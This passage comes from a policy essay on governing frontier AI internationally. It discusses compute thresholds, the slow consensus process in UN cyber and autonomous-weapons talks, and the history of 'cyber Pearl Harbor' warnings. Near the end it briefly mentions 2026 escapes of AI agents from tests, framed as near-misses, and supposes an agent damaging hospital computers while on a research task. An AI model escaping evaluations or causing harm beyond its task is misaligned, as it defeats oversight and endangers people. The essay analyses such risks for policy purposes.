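| Fivefold | 8 × 10²³ | About 23 days |

A fixed threshold may still cover the most capable models, because leading developers can use the same improvements to get more from their large clusters. It works much less well for keeping a particular dangerous capability, such as finding software flaws, out of wider use. Regulators could lower the threshold each year, but they would then have to monitor more developers and find smaller sites.

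### The open-weight lag and computing after training

Another objection is that open-weight models will soon match whatever a government restricts. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. This gap is only a rough guide to the open-weight lag, the time before an open-weight model matches the best hosted one. Some leading Chinese developers publish their weights, but Chinese models and open-weight models only partly overlap.

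If the open-weight lag is also about seven months, restricting only hosted models would give defenders roughly that long to prepare. Chip controls could extend that period, since developers need large clusters to train the strongest open-weight models. An agreement that included China would therefore be far more useful than one confined to American companies.

A limit on initial training also misses computing power that people use later. Developers can improve a model with further training, which Sastry and colleagues described in 2024 as typically much cheaper than the initial training. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare therefore sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training.

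Users can also get better results from a finished model by using more computing power to run it, for example by having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the best answer. A smaller model can sometimes match a larger one this way. Doing this on a large scale still takes many chips, so inspectors could measure the total computing power used. But data centres already used most of their AI computing power to run models for customers in 2024, and inspectors could not tell from electricity use whether a task was dangerous or ordinary business.

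Even a perfectly enforced training limit would not stop AI from improving. Finke points out that better data and algorithms would let developers achieve more over time without exceeding the limit.

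## The speed of UN consensus and the speed of AI

Governments that limited AI development would have to revise the limits often, because researchers keep getting more capability from the same computing power. The UN's record on cyber security suggests they would struggle to keep up. In Stanford FSI's *Big Frameworks Won't Fix AI's Global Governance Gaps*, a former South Korean delegate to the UN cyber talks says their most evident lesson is that new institutions and rules often take shape much more slowly than the technology they are meant to govern.

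The cyber norms process took 28 years to get from a first resolution to a permanent forum, including three delays with different causes.

| Delay | Cyber norms process | Length |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreeing that a problem exists** | From the first resolution in 1998 to the first substantive expert report in 2010 | About 12 years |
| **Agreeing on a rule** | From the 2010 report to the eleven norms in 2015 | About 5 years |
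| **Putting the rule into effect** | From 2015 to the present | 11 years so far |

The dividing lines are debatable. Governments arguably recognised a problem as soon as they adopted the 1998 resolution, although it still included a request for their views on what the basic terms meant.

The third delay has no clear end, because the norms are voluntary and never formally took effect. One practical measure, the directory of government contacts for cyber incidents, began operating almost nine years after the norms. The next tasks listed by EU Cyber Direct still include turning that directory into a working tool for crises and agreeing on what the norms mean for ransomware.

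Governments started faster on AI than on cyber security. The General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue less than three years after ChatGPT made the technology widely known. However, both were set up to study and discuss AI, so the Assembly has not gone much further than it did on cyber security in 1998.

### How one objection slows everyone down

The Global Mechanism makes all its decisions by consensus. If each state were 99% likely to accept a text and decided independently of the others, the chance that all would accept it would be about 82% (0.99²⁰) for a group of 20 and about 14% (0.99¹⁹³) for the UN's 193 members.

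The cyber talks do not follow this pattern. A small expert group failed in 2017, while groups open to every UN member reached agreement in 2021 and 2025. Many states follow their allies rather than deciding independently, and diplomats rewrite a text until the objectors accept it. The consensus rule therefore causes delay mainly through this rewriting. The rule also favors states that prefer the status quo. They lose nothing if the talks fail, so the states that want a new rule have to keep offering concessions.

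In 2026 much of the bargaining at the Mechanism was about procedure. At its organisational session in March, the new chair, Egriselda López, proposed appointing two facilitators for each of the two thematic groups, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The facilitators would lead discussions and pass recommendations to the plenary. The EU, Japan, Egypt, Nigeria and many others supported her, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. Russia, China, Iran, Belarus, Nicaragua and Cuba wanted member states to approve the appointments by consensus. CADE's *UN ICT security forum discusses procedures amid disagreement over facilitator roles* includes the United States among López's supporters.

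Russia and Iran objected. Russia pointed out that developed states make up less than a fifth of the UN's membership but would get half the posts. Iran said that negotiators had deliberately removed a clause that would have let the chair appoint facilitators. Egypt and Senegal replied that delay would waste the months between sessions.

Iran and Russia also objected that one item on the draft agenda for July did not precisely match a paragraph of the 2025 report. The EU and Canada refused to single out that paragraph, because they thought this would reopen the earlier deal. The session ended with neither dispute settled.

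The argument over the agenda had little effect in the end, since the plenary adopted agendas for both 2026 and 2027 by consensus in July. Delegations still disagreed about the facilitators at that meeting. EU Cyber Direct reports that the disagreement was less about the people than about how a state-run body should make decisions between plenaries.

**A single state's objection can also exclude an outside organisation.** In the first round of accreditation, states blocked 50 of the 92 applicants and did not have to give reasons. López consulted the objecting governments, but they did not change their positions. Defenders of the procedure say that every state had agreed to it.

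These vetoes probably affect the Mechanism's speed less directly than disputes among governments do. But many of the blocked organisations run networks or study attacks, and their staff would be among the first to notice that a norm no longer fitted the technology. The thematic groups might still hear from them as invited experts. Canada and its allies read the 2025 agreement as allowing this throughout the groups' work, while Russia wants member states to agree to each invitation.

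The thematic groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026, almost 17 months after states agreed to create them. Governments will review how the Mechanism works only every five years, so the practices they adopt now on experts and facilitators may last until about 2030.

The annual plenary can take up subjects that did not exist when states wrote its mandate, so not every decision has to wait five years. This is an improvement on the previous working group, which had no mandate to deal with AI. But EU Cyber Direct argues that the temporary groups reached agreement partly because their mandates were about to expire, and a permanent body has no such deadline.

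Even the meaning of consensus is in dispute. Global Partners Digital's *First Organisational Session of the Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026) notes that international bodies often apply consensus flexibly. Russia and Iran want it to cover every part of the thematic groups' work, including their agendas and recommendations. If they succeed, one government will be able to stop the work at many more points.

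### How far AI could move in one review cycle

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR, one of the organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack, found that the time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Later estimates from Britain's AI Security Institute and from Anthropic are closer to four months.

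If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. Over a five-year review cycle, a seven-month doubling time gives a factor of 2^(60/7), or about 380, and a four-month doubling time gives 2^(60/4), or about 33,000.

| Interval | Months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two annual plenaries | 12 | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
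| From agreeing to create the thematic groups to their first meeting | 17 | 5.4-fold | 19-fold |
| Five-year review cycle | 60 | 380-fold | 33,000-fold |

**These figures extend a fitted trend and are not a forecast.** METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, and by May 2026 it had already measured one model at "at least 16 hours". From a starting point of 16 hours, 380-fold growth would mean tasks that take a person about three years of full-time work, and 33,000-fold growth would mean tasks that take about 260 years, which nobody could time a person doing. The two five-year figures differ by a factor of almost 90 only because they assume different doubling times.

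The one-year figures rely on much less extrapolation. Even at the slower rate, diplomats should probably expect noticeably more capable models at each plenary. Whether this makes a norm obsolete depends on what the norm says, since some rules about a model's use can still apply as its time horizon grows.

### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

The UN's talks on autonomous weapons are a closer comparison than the cyber talks, because they concern machines that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human approval. Not all of these weapons use AI, but AI can make their behaviour harder to predict. The Global Dialogue's civilian mandate excludes autonomous weapons.

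The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, blinding lasers and other weapons. Its 128 member states make decisions by consensus. They held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

The group's instructions changed slowly. In December 2021 the members told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN, 2022). Two years later they asked for elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025). The group's chair told a UN preparatory meeting that the group adopted its report on those elements on 4 September 2026.

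By then most governments wanted to go further. In October, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and nine states, including China, abstained, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Agenda on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Rules*. But the Assembly's resolution could not change how the Convention makes decisions.

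The Convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning because it objected to EU observers and civil society organisations taking part. Governments then spent much of the week in closed meetings.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the text through the last night. Løvold favours a treaty and blames both countries for the result. His account has these steps:

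- **Earlier in the week**, a clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- **By Thursday evening**, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
- **On Friday afternoon**, the draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
- **At about 2 a.m. on Saturday**, it proposed to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", and no longer said that the instrument would be binding.
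- **By 3:30 a.m.**, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The conference president, Julien Thoni, confirmed part of this when he told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also reports that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome.

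The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument. They are to recommend its legal form in 2028, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). Since any one state can still block a protocol at that point, the new mandate postpones the main disagreement. The procedural disputes also stopped the conference from formally reviewing how the Convention is working.

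Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, nevertheless called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). In a statement on the conference's outcome, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate such an instrument (ICRC, 2026).

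Nakamitsu has a point, since the group's task has advanced in five years from "possible measures" to a whole instrument. But the UN Secretary-General wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Even if the experts recommend one on time, governments will have spent 14 years on the first two delays, and countries will still have to ratify it.

### Rules that outlast a technology

A rule becomes outdated only if it depends on something that has changed. A ban on training runs above a fixed number of operations may be outdated within a few years, but a norm against damaging another country's power grid applies whatever software the attacker uses. The common argument that AI changes faster than governments can agree, so any rules they agree on will fail, is therefore incomplete.

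The eleven cyber norms mostly concern conduct, which helps explain why the Mechanism could inherit them unchanged after eleven years. The much older laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, so attackers using these weapons must still distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians.

Some of these rules nevertheless depend on intent or knowledge, which may be absent when an agent acts. Norm (f) covers only activity that "intentionally" damages critical infrastructure. If an agent damages a hospital's computers while pursuing an ordinary research task, it may be that nobody intended the damage. Norm (c) has a similar weakness because it depends on what a state knows. EU Cyber Direct similarly warns that autonomy strains norms written for conduct that humans direct. General principles may therefore still apply as models get faster, but need rewriting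 as models act more independently.

### A binding regulation in about two years

Governments have also made a detailed cyber rule quickly. While the all-member UN talks stalled, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe, was working on car cybersecurity. Stanford FSI says its discussions started in 2018, though preparatory work may have begun earlier. In 2020 the forum approved UN Regulation No. 155, which requires carmakers to manage cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life. An authority audits the company and can refuse to approve a type of car that does not meet the requirements.

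Several conditions made this easier. The forum had already set vehicle standards, such as those for seat belts, for decades, and governments already had authorities that approved cars for sale. Manufacturers wanted one set of rules for many markets. The countries involved adopt regulations by a four-fifths majority, and a country that disagrees with a regulation can decline to apply it.

Putting the rule into effect still took longer than agreeing on it. The regulation came into force in January 2021. The EU required it for new vehicle types from July 2022 and for all new vehicles from July 2024, four years after the forum approved it.

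Stanford FSI concludes that governments should spend more effort on adapting existing regulations to AI than on building new AI frameworks. This is good advice for AI inside a car or a medical device, where a regulator already decides what a company may sell. It helps less with a frontier model that can write software, answer medical questions and break into computers, because no existing authority approves such a model for all its uses. A car regulator might require a driving system to be safe, but it would have no reason to examine whether the underlying model could harm a hospital.

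Neither the United States nor China belongs to the agreement behind UN Regulation No. 155 on vehicle cybersecurity, but their carmakers must comply with the regulation to sell in countries that apply it. A similar condition of sale might bind an AI developer that wants European or Japanese customers, even without its home government's consent. It would not cover a model the developer uses only internally.

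### What a vote achieved on cybercrime

The UN cybercrime convention shows how much difference voting can make among rival states. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to approve a Russian-backed proposal to draft the treaty. The United States and the EU's members opposed it. Under a consensus rule, any of them could have stopped the talks from starting.

Once the talks were going ahead, their opponents had a reason to take part and influence the text. The negotiators aimed for consensus, but their rules allowed a two-thirds vote if they could not reach it. The voting rule mattered at the last session in August 2024, when Iran asked for votes to delete some of the human rights safeguards and lost. The Assembly adopted the convention that December without a vote.

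The process still took five years, the same as one review cycle at the Global Mechanism, though the pandemic delayed its start. The convention then needed 40 ratifications to enter into force, and it binds only states that ratify it. Voting can also keep one state from blocking a treaty without ensuring that the treaty is good. Human rights groups and technology companies objected that the convention's powers to collect electronic evidence were too broad.

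The cybercrime convention also had an easier subject than an AI treaty would. It mainly requires governments to criminalize certain acts and help each other investigate them, and most governments already want to catch fraudsters. It does not require a leading power to give up a technological advantage.

### Procedure, rivalry or a shared dislike of limits

Whether a different decision rule would speed up agreement on AI depends on what caused the earlier delays. Stanford FSI emphasises rivalry. Its author, who represented South Korea in the UN cyber talks in 2021–22, saw delegates on both sides put more effort into opposing rivals' proposals than into finding common ground. Delegates found it hard to agree even on administrative annual reports.

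The dates only partly support that explanation. The expert group agreed on the eleven norms in 2015, a year after Russia seized Crimea. The working group that met throughout the full-scale war in Ukraine still reached consensus in 2025, largely by keeping the old norms and moving the dispute over binding rules into the new forum. Rivalry may therefore limit what states can agree on more than it stops them from agreeing.

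| Process | How states decided | Position of the major powers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber norms, 2015 | Consensus | Rivals | Eleven voluntary norms |
| Fifth cyber expert group, 2017 | Consensus | Rivals | No substantive report |
| Cybercrime convention, 2019–24 | Vote possible | Rivals | Treaty text in five years |
| Regulation No. 155, 2018–20 | Four-fifths majority | Little rivalry over car security | Binding regulation in about two years |
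| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | Consensus | United States and Russia both against a binding mandate | Two more years of talks |

The cyber delays most likely came from rivalry and the consensus rule together, because rival states had a reason to obstruct each other and the rule let any one of them do so. Neither factor fully explains the delays alone. Under the same consensus rule, states agreed on norms in 2015 but produced no report in 2017, and rivals still completed the cybercrime convention. No. 155 had both a majority rule and little rivalry, so we can't tell from its speed which factor mattered more.

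In the weapons talks, the United States and Russia both opposed an immediate mandate for binding rules, even though they are rivals. Head Topics reports that the United States had proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes the reluctant countries as those that have the technology. They seem to share an interest in avoiding limits on it.

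If procedure is the main obstacle for AI, governments can choose another forum. The General Assembly could start negotiations by majority vote, as campaigners already suggest for autonomous weapons. A smaller group of willing countries could move even faster. The cybercrime convention suggests that a treaty would still take several years, so negotiators would need to write general duties into it and leave technical limits to a body that could update them by majority vote.

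If rivalry is the main obstacle, a vote in the Assembly would achieve much less. The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power and legal authority over the leading developers, so a treaty that either refused to join would leave much of frontier AI uncovered. An agreement between the two would avoid nearly 200 possible vetoes, though each would still have to trust the other. The Global Dialogue cannot substitute for such an agreement, not least because the United States stayed outside it or at its margins (Aneja and Gupta, *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026).

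If the leading powers do not want limits, better relations between them may not help, and they might even work together to block a treaty. Other countries could then use their own markets, as No. 155 does, by setting conditions on the models that companies sell there. To restrain unreleased models, these countries would have to persuade Washington and Beijing that limits serve American and Chinese interests.

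## The record of cyber Pearl Harbor warnings

Governments are more likely to limit a technology if they fear it will cause a catastrophe. In cyber security, the best-known warning of this kind is of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". American officials and security specialists have repeated it since 1991, but no such attack has happened.

### What the warnings predicted

Leon Panetta gave the most famous version in October 2012, when he was US defence secretary. Straub (2021), in *Defining, Evaluating, Preparing for and Responding to a Cyber Pearl Harbor*, quotes him as describing an attack that would "cause physical destruction and the loss of life" and would "paralyze and shock the nation". His words suggest four tests, and an attack would have to meet all of them:

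- **Deliberate**: someone attacks on purpose, so a software fault does not count.
- **Sudden**: most of the harm comes within hours or days.
- **Physical**: the attack destroys equipment or kills or injures people, as well as affecting data or money.
- **National**: it disrupts life across a country, not only in one company or region.

Other people have used the phrase more loosely. The director of the US National Security Agency applied it to North Korea's hacking of Sony Pictures, which was meant to stop the release of a film. Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser, spoke of "daily digital Pearl Harbors". By these looser definitions, a cyber Pearl Harbor has already happened many times, but the kind of attack Panetta predicted has not happened.

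Straub tries to clarify this by separating an attacker's goal, the event itself and its effect on the public. An attack would have a Pearl Harbor "impact" if it made people see the need for action, as the Japanese attack did in 1941. That helps to explain what speakers mean, but even a small attack could have this effect, so anyone checking whether a catastrophe happened has to look at the event itself.

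### Who gave the warnings

Several people have some claim to the phrase, including Winn Schwartau, a security consultant who warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in June 1991. Early critics included the writer George Smith, who compared many cyber threats to ghost stories in 1998.

Lawson and Middleton, in *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (2019), used rhetorical and content analysis to trace the phrase through American public debate from 1991 to 2016. They found that it nearly always meant an attack on critical infrastructure with catastrophic physical effects. Government officials did the most to spread the idea, and the press repeated their claims uncritically. The claims often lacked evidence and were vague about who would attack.

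The supposed attacker also kept changing. According to Lawson's *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, American experts mainly worried about foreign spies in the 1980s and about terrorists in the 1990s. The focus shifted to states when George W. Bush took office, returned to terrorists after the attacks of September 2001, and expanded to include Saddam Hussein's Iraq before the 2003 war.

This vagueness weakens the claim that an attack was close, because an attack requires someone with both the means and a reason. It doesn't show that power stations and water systems were safe, since a system can be easy to attack before anyone wants to attack it.

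Lawson and Middleton argue in C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet, that the warnings also did harm, because constant talk of disaster left the United States focused on the wrong threat when Russia interfered in the 2016 presidential election. Months earlier, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had told Congress that "cyber Armageddon" was not the real threat. It is hard to show that the warnings caused the failure in 2016. Officials might have underestimated Russian interference anyway, and Clapper's testimony suggests that the warnings had not persuaded everyone.

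### What cyberattacks have done instead

The most serious attacks on record each fail at least one of the four tests.

| Attack | Sudden? | Physical? | National? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stuxnet**, discovered in 2010 | No | Yes, it damaged Iranian centrifuges | No |
| **Blackout in western Ukraine**, 2015 | Yes | No lasting damage | No, it affected under 1% of the population |
| **WannaCry**, 2017 | Yes | Perhaps, through delayed hospital care | No |
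| **NotPetya**, 2017 | Yes | No, it destroyed data | Yes, in Ukraine |
| **Colonial Pipeline**, 2021 | Yes | No damage to the pipeline | No, but it affected much of the US East Coast |
| **Ransomware in US hospitals**, 2016–21 | No, there were many separate attacks | Yes, some patients died | No |

WannaCry and NotPetya were the costliest of these, with combined losses of more than $10 billion. Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* cites an estimate, from one security expert who helped with the recovery, that NotPetya disabled 500,000 computers in Ukraine alone. The attack reached 65 countries and reduced Ukraine's 2017 GDP by about 0.5%.

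WannaCry disrupted British hospitals, led to almost 20,000 cancelled appointments and cost about £92 million, according to the medical article *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day. However, total activity across the health service in England that week did not differ significantly from normal.

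Whether WannaCry killed anyone is unclear. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that hospitals more affected by WannaCry had higher mortality scores. But the scores cover all of 2017 and the attack lasted days, so the higher scores may reflect other problems that made these hospitals both easier to infect and less safe.

In May 2021 criminals encrypted business computers at Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution and began to restart it five days later. Drivers rushed to buy petrol, and many filling stations ran out. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the US government later recovered roughly half of it.

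### How many people ransomware has killed

The best evidence of deaths from cyberattacks comes from American hospitals hit by ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. For *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) built a database of these attacks and linked it to claims from Medicare, the US public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65.

Hospitals hit by ransomware differ from those that were not, so a simple comparison of the two groups could mislead. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* covers 4,531 American hospitals, 163 of which were attacked between 2016 and 2021. The attacked hospitals had average revenue of $361 million, compared with $222 million for the others. Neprash and colleagues therefore compared each attacked hospital with hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks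 later. These groups were probably more alike, since criminals eventually chose both.

The number of patients hospitals treated fell by 17–24% in the first week of a ransomware attack and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34–38%. Looking only at these patients avoids a possible distortion, because ambulances may take new patients elsewhere during an attack, and those who still arrive may be more or less ill than usual.

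SecureWorld (2024), a cyber security news site, describes the increase as going from about three to four deaths per 100 hospitalized Medicare patients. The researchers estimated in 2023 that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Neprash told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that the study was still in peer review, and an economics journal has since published it.

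The toll is probably higher, since the estimate leaves out patients with other insurance or none. Even if it were several times higher, the deaths would be spread over six years and many hospitals, which is very different from the attack Panetta warned of. But the estimate shows that a cyberattack can kill people without anyone noticing. The Blavatnik School of Government essay points out that official statistics in most developed countries tend to attribute no deaths to cyberattacks. When a patient is already critically ill, no doctor can say for certain that the attack caused the death.

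### A forecast with a deadline

Most warnings of a cyber Pearl Harbor gave no date, so their supporters can always say that it is still to come. The Pew Research Center and Elon University instead asked people whether, by 2025, a major cyberattack would have done "widespread harm" to a country's security and its ability to protect itself and its population. Pew's *Cyber Attacks Likely to Increase* (2014) defined widespread harm as significant loss of life, or loss, damage or theft of property "at the levels of tens of billions of dollars". Of the 1,642 people who answered, 61% said yes and 39% said no.

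Pew Research Center and Elon University invited more than 12,000 people, including members of the interested public, and counted whoever chose to reply between November 2013 and January 2014, so the respondents were not a representative sample of experts. About 84% of them lived in North America, and only 8% described themselves mainly as technology developers or administrators.

The 61% is also not a probability, because someone who thought such an attack was 55% likely would have answered yes, and so would someone who was certain of it. Some of those who said yes seem to have had a weaker claim in mind. One declined to say that a major attack would have caused widespread harm, and wrote only that "the risks will be there". Others argued that major attacks had already happened, citing Stuxnet.

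By Pew's definition, the predicted attack most likely did not happen. Estimated deaths from ransomware are too few and are spread across many attacks. Losses from WannaCry and NotPetya together barely reach tens of billions of dollars, and Pew asked about one attack and one nation. Ukraine's GDP was about $110 billion in 2017, so a 0.5% fall was roughly $0.6 billion. An enormously expensive attack between 2022 and 2025 could change this conclusion, but the Blavatnik essay, from 2024 or later, still reports that the predicted catastrophes have not happened.

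Someone could answer yes by adding up losses from every attack over the period, but that would address a different question. Jeremy Epstein, a computer scientist who took part, predicted something close to this, with billions of dollars of damage to manufacturers and utilities building up so slowly that people would accept it as another cost.

### Why the catastrophe has not happened

Ciaran Martin, who led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre until 2020, wrote the Blavatnik essay and gives three explanations in it.

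Martin's first argument is that people rarely leave safety entirely to computers. In August 2023 Britain's air traffic control system failed by accident. Airlines cancelled many flights, but every plane already in the air landed safely, because pilots could fly manually and talk to the ground by other means. When railway signals fail, trains are supposed to stop. An attacker can therefore cause chaos in transport much more easily than mass casualties. Martin makes an exception for healthcare, where treatment suffers as soon as the computers stop, and the hospital deaths support him.

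**Martin's second explanation is that only a few actors have the most destructive tools.** Most of these actors are states, which think about the consequences before using the tools. American officials believe China could launch devastating attacks on US infrastructure but probably would not outside a serious confrontation, most likely over Taiwan.

The third is that attackers and defenders can use the same tools. For example, both scan the internet for computers that lack the latest security updates. When security companies find malicious code or a flaw, they commonly publish a fix that everyone can use. Defenders have lost many individual contests, but Martin sees no period in which attackers had a general advantage.

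Maschmeyer thinks the difficulty lies in how cyber operations work. Attackers have to get into a system that someone else designed and stay hidden until they act. He argues that this forces a trade-off between three things:

- **speed**, the time from starting an operation to producing an effect;
- **intensity**, how severe the effect is and how many targets it reaches;
- **control**, over the system and over what happens to it.

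Attackers who work faster have less time to study the target, so they are more likely to make mistakes. Reaching more or better-protected systems raises the chance of discovery. Careful control takes time and usually means choosing fewer targets. Stuxnet was intense and well controlled, but it took five years to develop.

He tested this on five Russian operations against Ukraine. Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence, carried out at least four of them.

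| Operation | Time to develop | Effect | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2–3 months | Computers out of action for up to 20 hours | Staff restored them from backups before the vote |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without power for up to six hours | Staff switched to manual control |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv without power for 75 minutes | Manual control, and a mistake by the hackers |
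| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Huge losses of data | It spread out of control, even to a Russian state oil company |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 victims | The hackers limited its spread |

None of the five operations scored highly on speed, intensity and control together, which fits the theory. But five is a small sample, and the times depend on when Maschmeyer starts counting. His 31 months for the second attack on the grid include the 19 spent on the first. If he counted only the extra 12 months, the more ambitious attack would look quicker to develop than the first, which is the opposite of what he predicts. Including the earlier work is reasonable, because the hackers built on what they had learned, but it may make the pattern look neater than it is.

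Healey (2022) objects that Maschmeyer's low estimate of what cyber operations can achieve ignores several important factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replies that the trade-off applies in every setting, and that cyber operations become less effective as a state's goals become more important and urgent. An article in War on the Rocks attributes the slowness of American operations to how US Cyber Command is organised, which it traces to the patient habits of an intelligence agency. If that is right, a state could remove part of the constraint by reorganising.

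Maschmeyer's theory is also limited because it addresses whether an attack helps the state behind it, not how much it harms the victims. NotPetya did so much damage partly because its makers lost control of it. The trade-off therefore explains well why states have not carried out a precise, crippling strike. It is less reassuring about attackers who do not care where the damage falls, and for them Martin's point about who has the tools matters more.

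Many of Pew's respondents preferred **deterrence** as the explanation. They thought fear of retaliation would restrain states, as it did in the Cold War. On this view, states can carry out a cyber Pearl Harbor but choose not to, whereas Maschmeyer doubts that they could do it reliably.

Ukraine offers some evidence on whether deterrence or technical difficulty has limited the harm from cyberattacks, because Russia had less to fear from Ukrainian retaliation than from American. In 2016 Sandworm used software designed to switch off devices that protect electrical equipment, which could have caused lasting damage. This failed because the hackers had entered network addresses in the wrong order, but an attacker held back by deterrence would not have tried it. Russia also had strong reason to cause as much damage as it could after its full-scale invasion in 2022, yet it damaged the power grid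 far more with missiles than by hacking. Difficulty therefore explains the limited harm in Ukraine better than deterrence does, though deterrence may still explain why Russia and China have not tried anything similar against the United States.

### Whether the warnings prevented the attack

A defender of the warnings could argue that they prevented the attack by frightening governments and companies into protecting themselves. If so, the absence of an attack is a success for the officials who gave the warnings and no reason to mock them.

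In *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, Lawson, a critic of cyber Pearl Harbor warnings, concedes that they seem to have succeeded politically. The United States appointed a White House cyber security coordinator and created Cyber Command, and Congress considered several bills. Lawson thinks the warnings also encouraged governments to favour military and centralised responses over making systems easier to repair.

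The second half needs evidence that these measures stopped an attack that would otherwise have been catastrophic. James Lewis of CSIS compared the protection of critical infrastructure to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. He was complaining that Russia had found another route in 2016, but his comparison also gives the second half some indirect support, because attackers have a reason to go around a defence only if it is an obstacle.

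Ukraine's experience is evidence against the reply. All the electricity companies that Sandworm attacked in 2015 had discovered the intrusion months before, but none acted on it. The software company through which NotPetya spread had not updated its server since 2013. Poor defences made these attacks easier, yet neither became a cyber Pearl Harbor. Ukraine's grid operator restored power much faster in 2016 than the companies had in 2015, but it had learned from the earlier attack rather than from a prediction.

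The explanations are compatible, and several are probably partly true. They do lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is important | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Safety does not depend wholly on computers | Accidental computer failures also kill few people, except where there is no good manual substitute | Fairly strong, from air traffic control and hospitals |
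| Few actors have the strongest tools | Harm increases when the tools spread | Some, from the leaked exploit that WannaCry and NotPetya used |
| Defenders use the same tools | Attackers often try, and defenders often stop them | Mostly secret |
| Speed, intensity and control conflict | Ambitious attacks fail or spread too far even when nothing deters the attacker | Good in Ukraine, little from elsewhere |
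| Deterrence | States hold back in peacetime and attack effectively in war | Weak in Ukraine, untested between the United States and China |
| Warnings prompted defences | Industries that took the warnings seriously suffer less than similar ones that did not | No good comparison |

Researchers could test the claim about warnings by comparing similar companies, such as electricity suppliers in states that tightened their security rules at different times. They would need to know how often each company was attacked and how often the attacks succeeded, because a company with no incidents may have good defences or may never have been attacked.

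Intelligence agencies and security companies hold much of that information. If old records showed that attackers repeatedly came close to shutting down a national grid but failed because of protections adopted after the warnings, the case for the warnings would be much stronger. If the records showed hardly any serious attempts, deterrence or the difficulty of the task would be the more likely explanation.

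## What that record implies for warnings of AI catastrophe

People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe often cite the cyber Pearl Harbor that never came. Their argument has four premises:

1. Experts warned of a cyber catastrophe for decades.
2. The catastrophe did not come.
3. Warnings about AI are of the same kind.
4. The people who give them have something to gain.

They conclude that we should discount warnings about AI.

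*AI and Cyber*, Tom Johansmeyer's 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, relies mainly on the third premise. In 1993 two analysts at RAND announced that cyberwar was coming. By Johansmeyer's count, almost twenty years passed before the scholar Thomas Rid answered that it had never happened and probably never would. Johansmeyer thinks AI is following the same path, with talk of arms races and extinction that goes beyond the evidence. He considers exaggeration the greater danger, because frightened governments may escalate a conflict or neglect more pressing problems.

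The first two premises are mostly right. Officials did more than specialists to spread the cyber warnings, though many specialists also spread them. No attack has matched Leon Panetta's description.

However, a count of catastrophes leaves out near-misses. Leo Simonovich, who runs industrial cyber security at Siemens Energy, argues in POWER's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* that operators of critical infrastructure should treat the 2026 escapes of AI agents from tests as near-misses. A year with several such escapes is less reassuring than a year with none, even if neither ends in disaster.

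### Are warnings about AI of the same kind?

Part of Johansmeyer's evidence is that people who write about AI and cyber security often use "could" and "may", as people did about cyberwar. He infers that they lack experience to draw on, and he is right. But an honest forecaster would use the same words about a real danger that had not yet happened, so the wording does not help us tell a real danger from an imaginary one.

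It is more useful to compare what the warnings predict. Those of 2026 differ a good deal:

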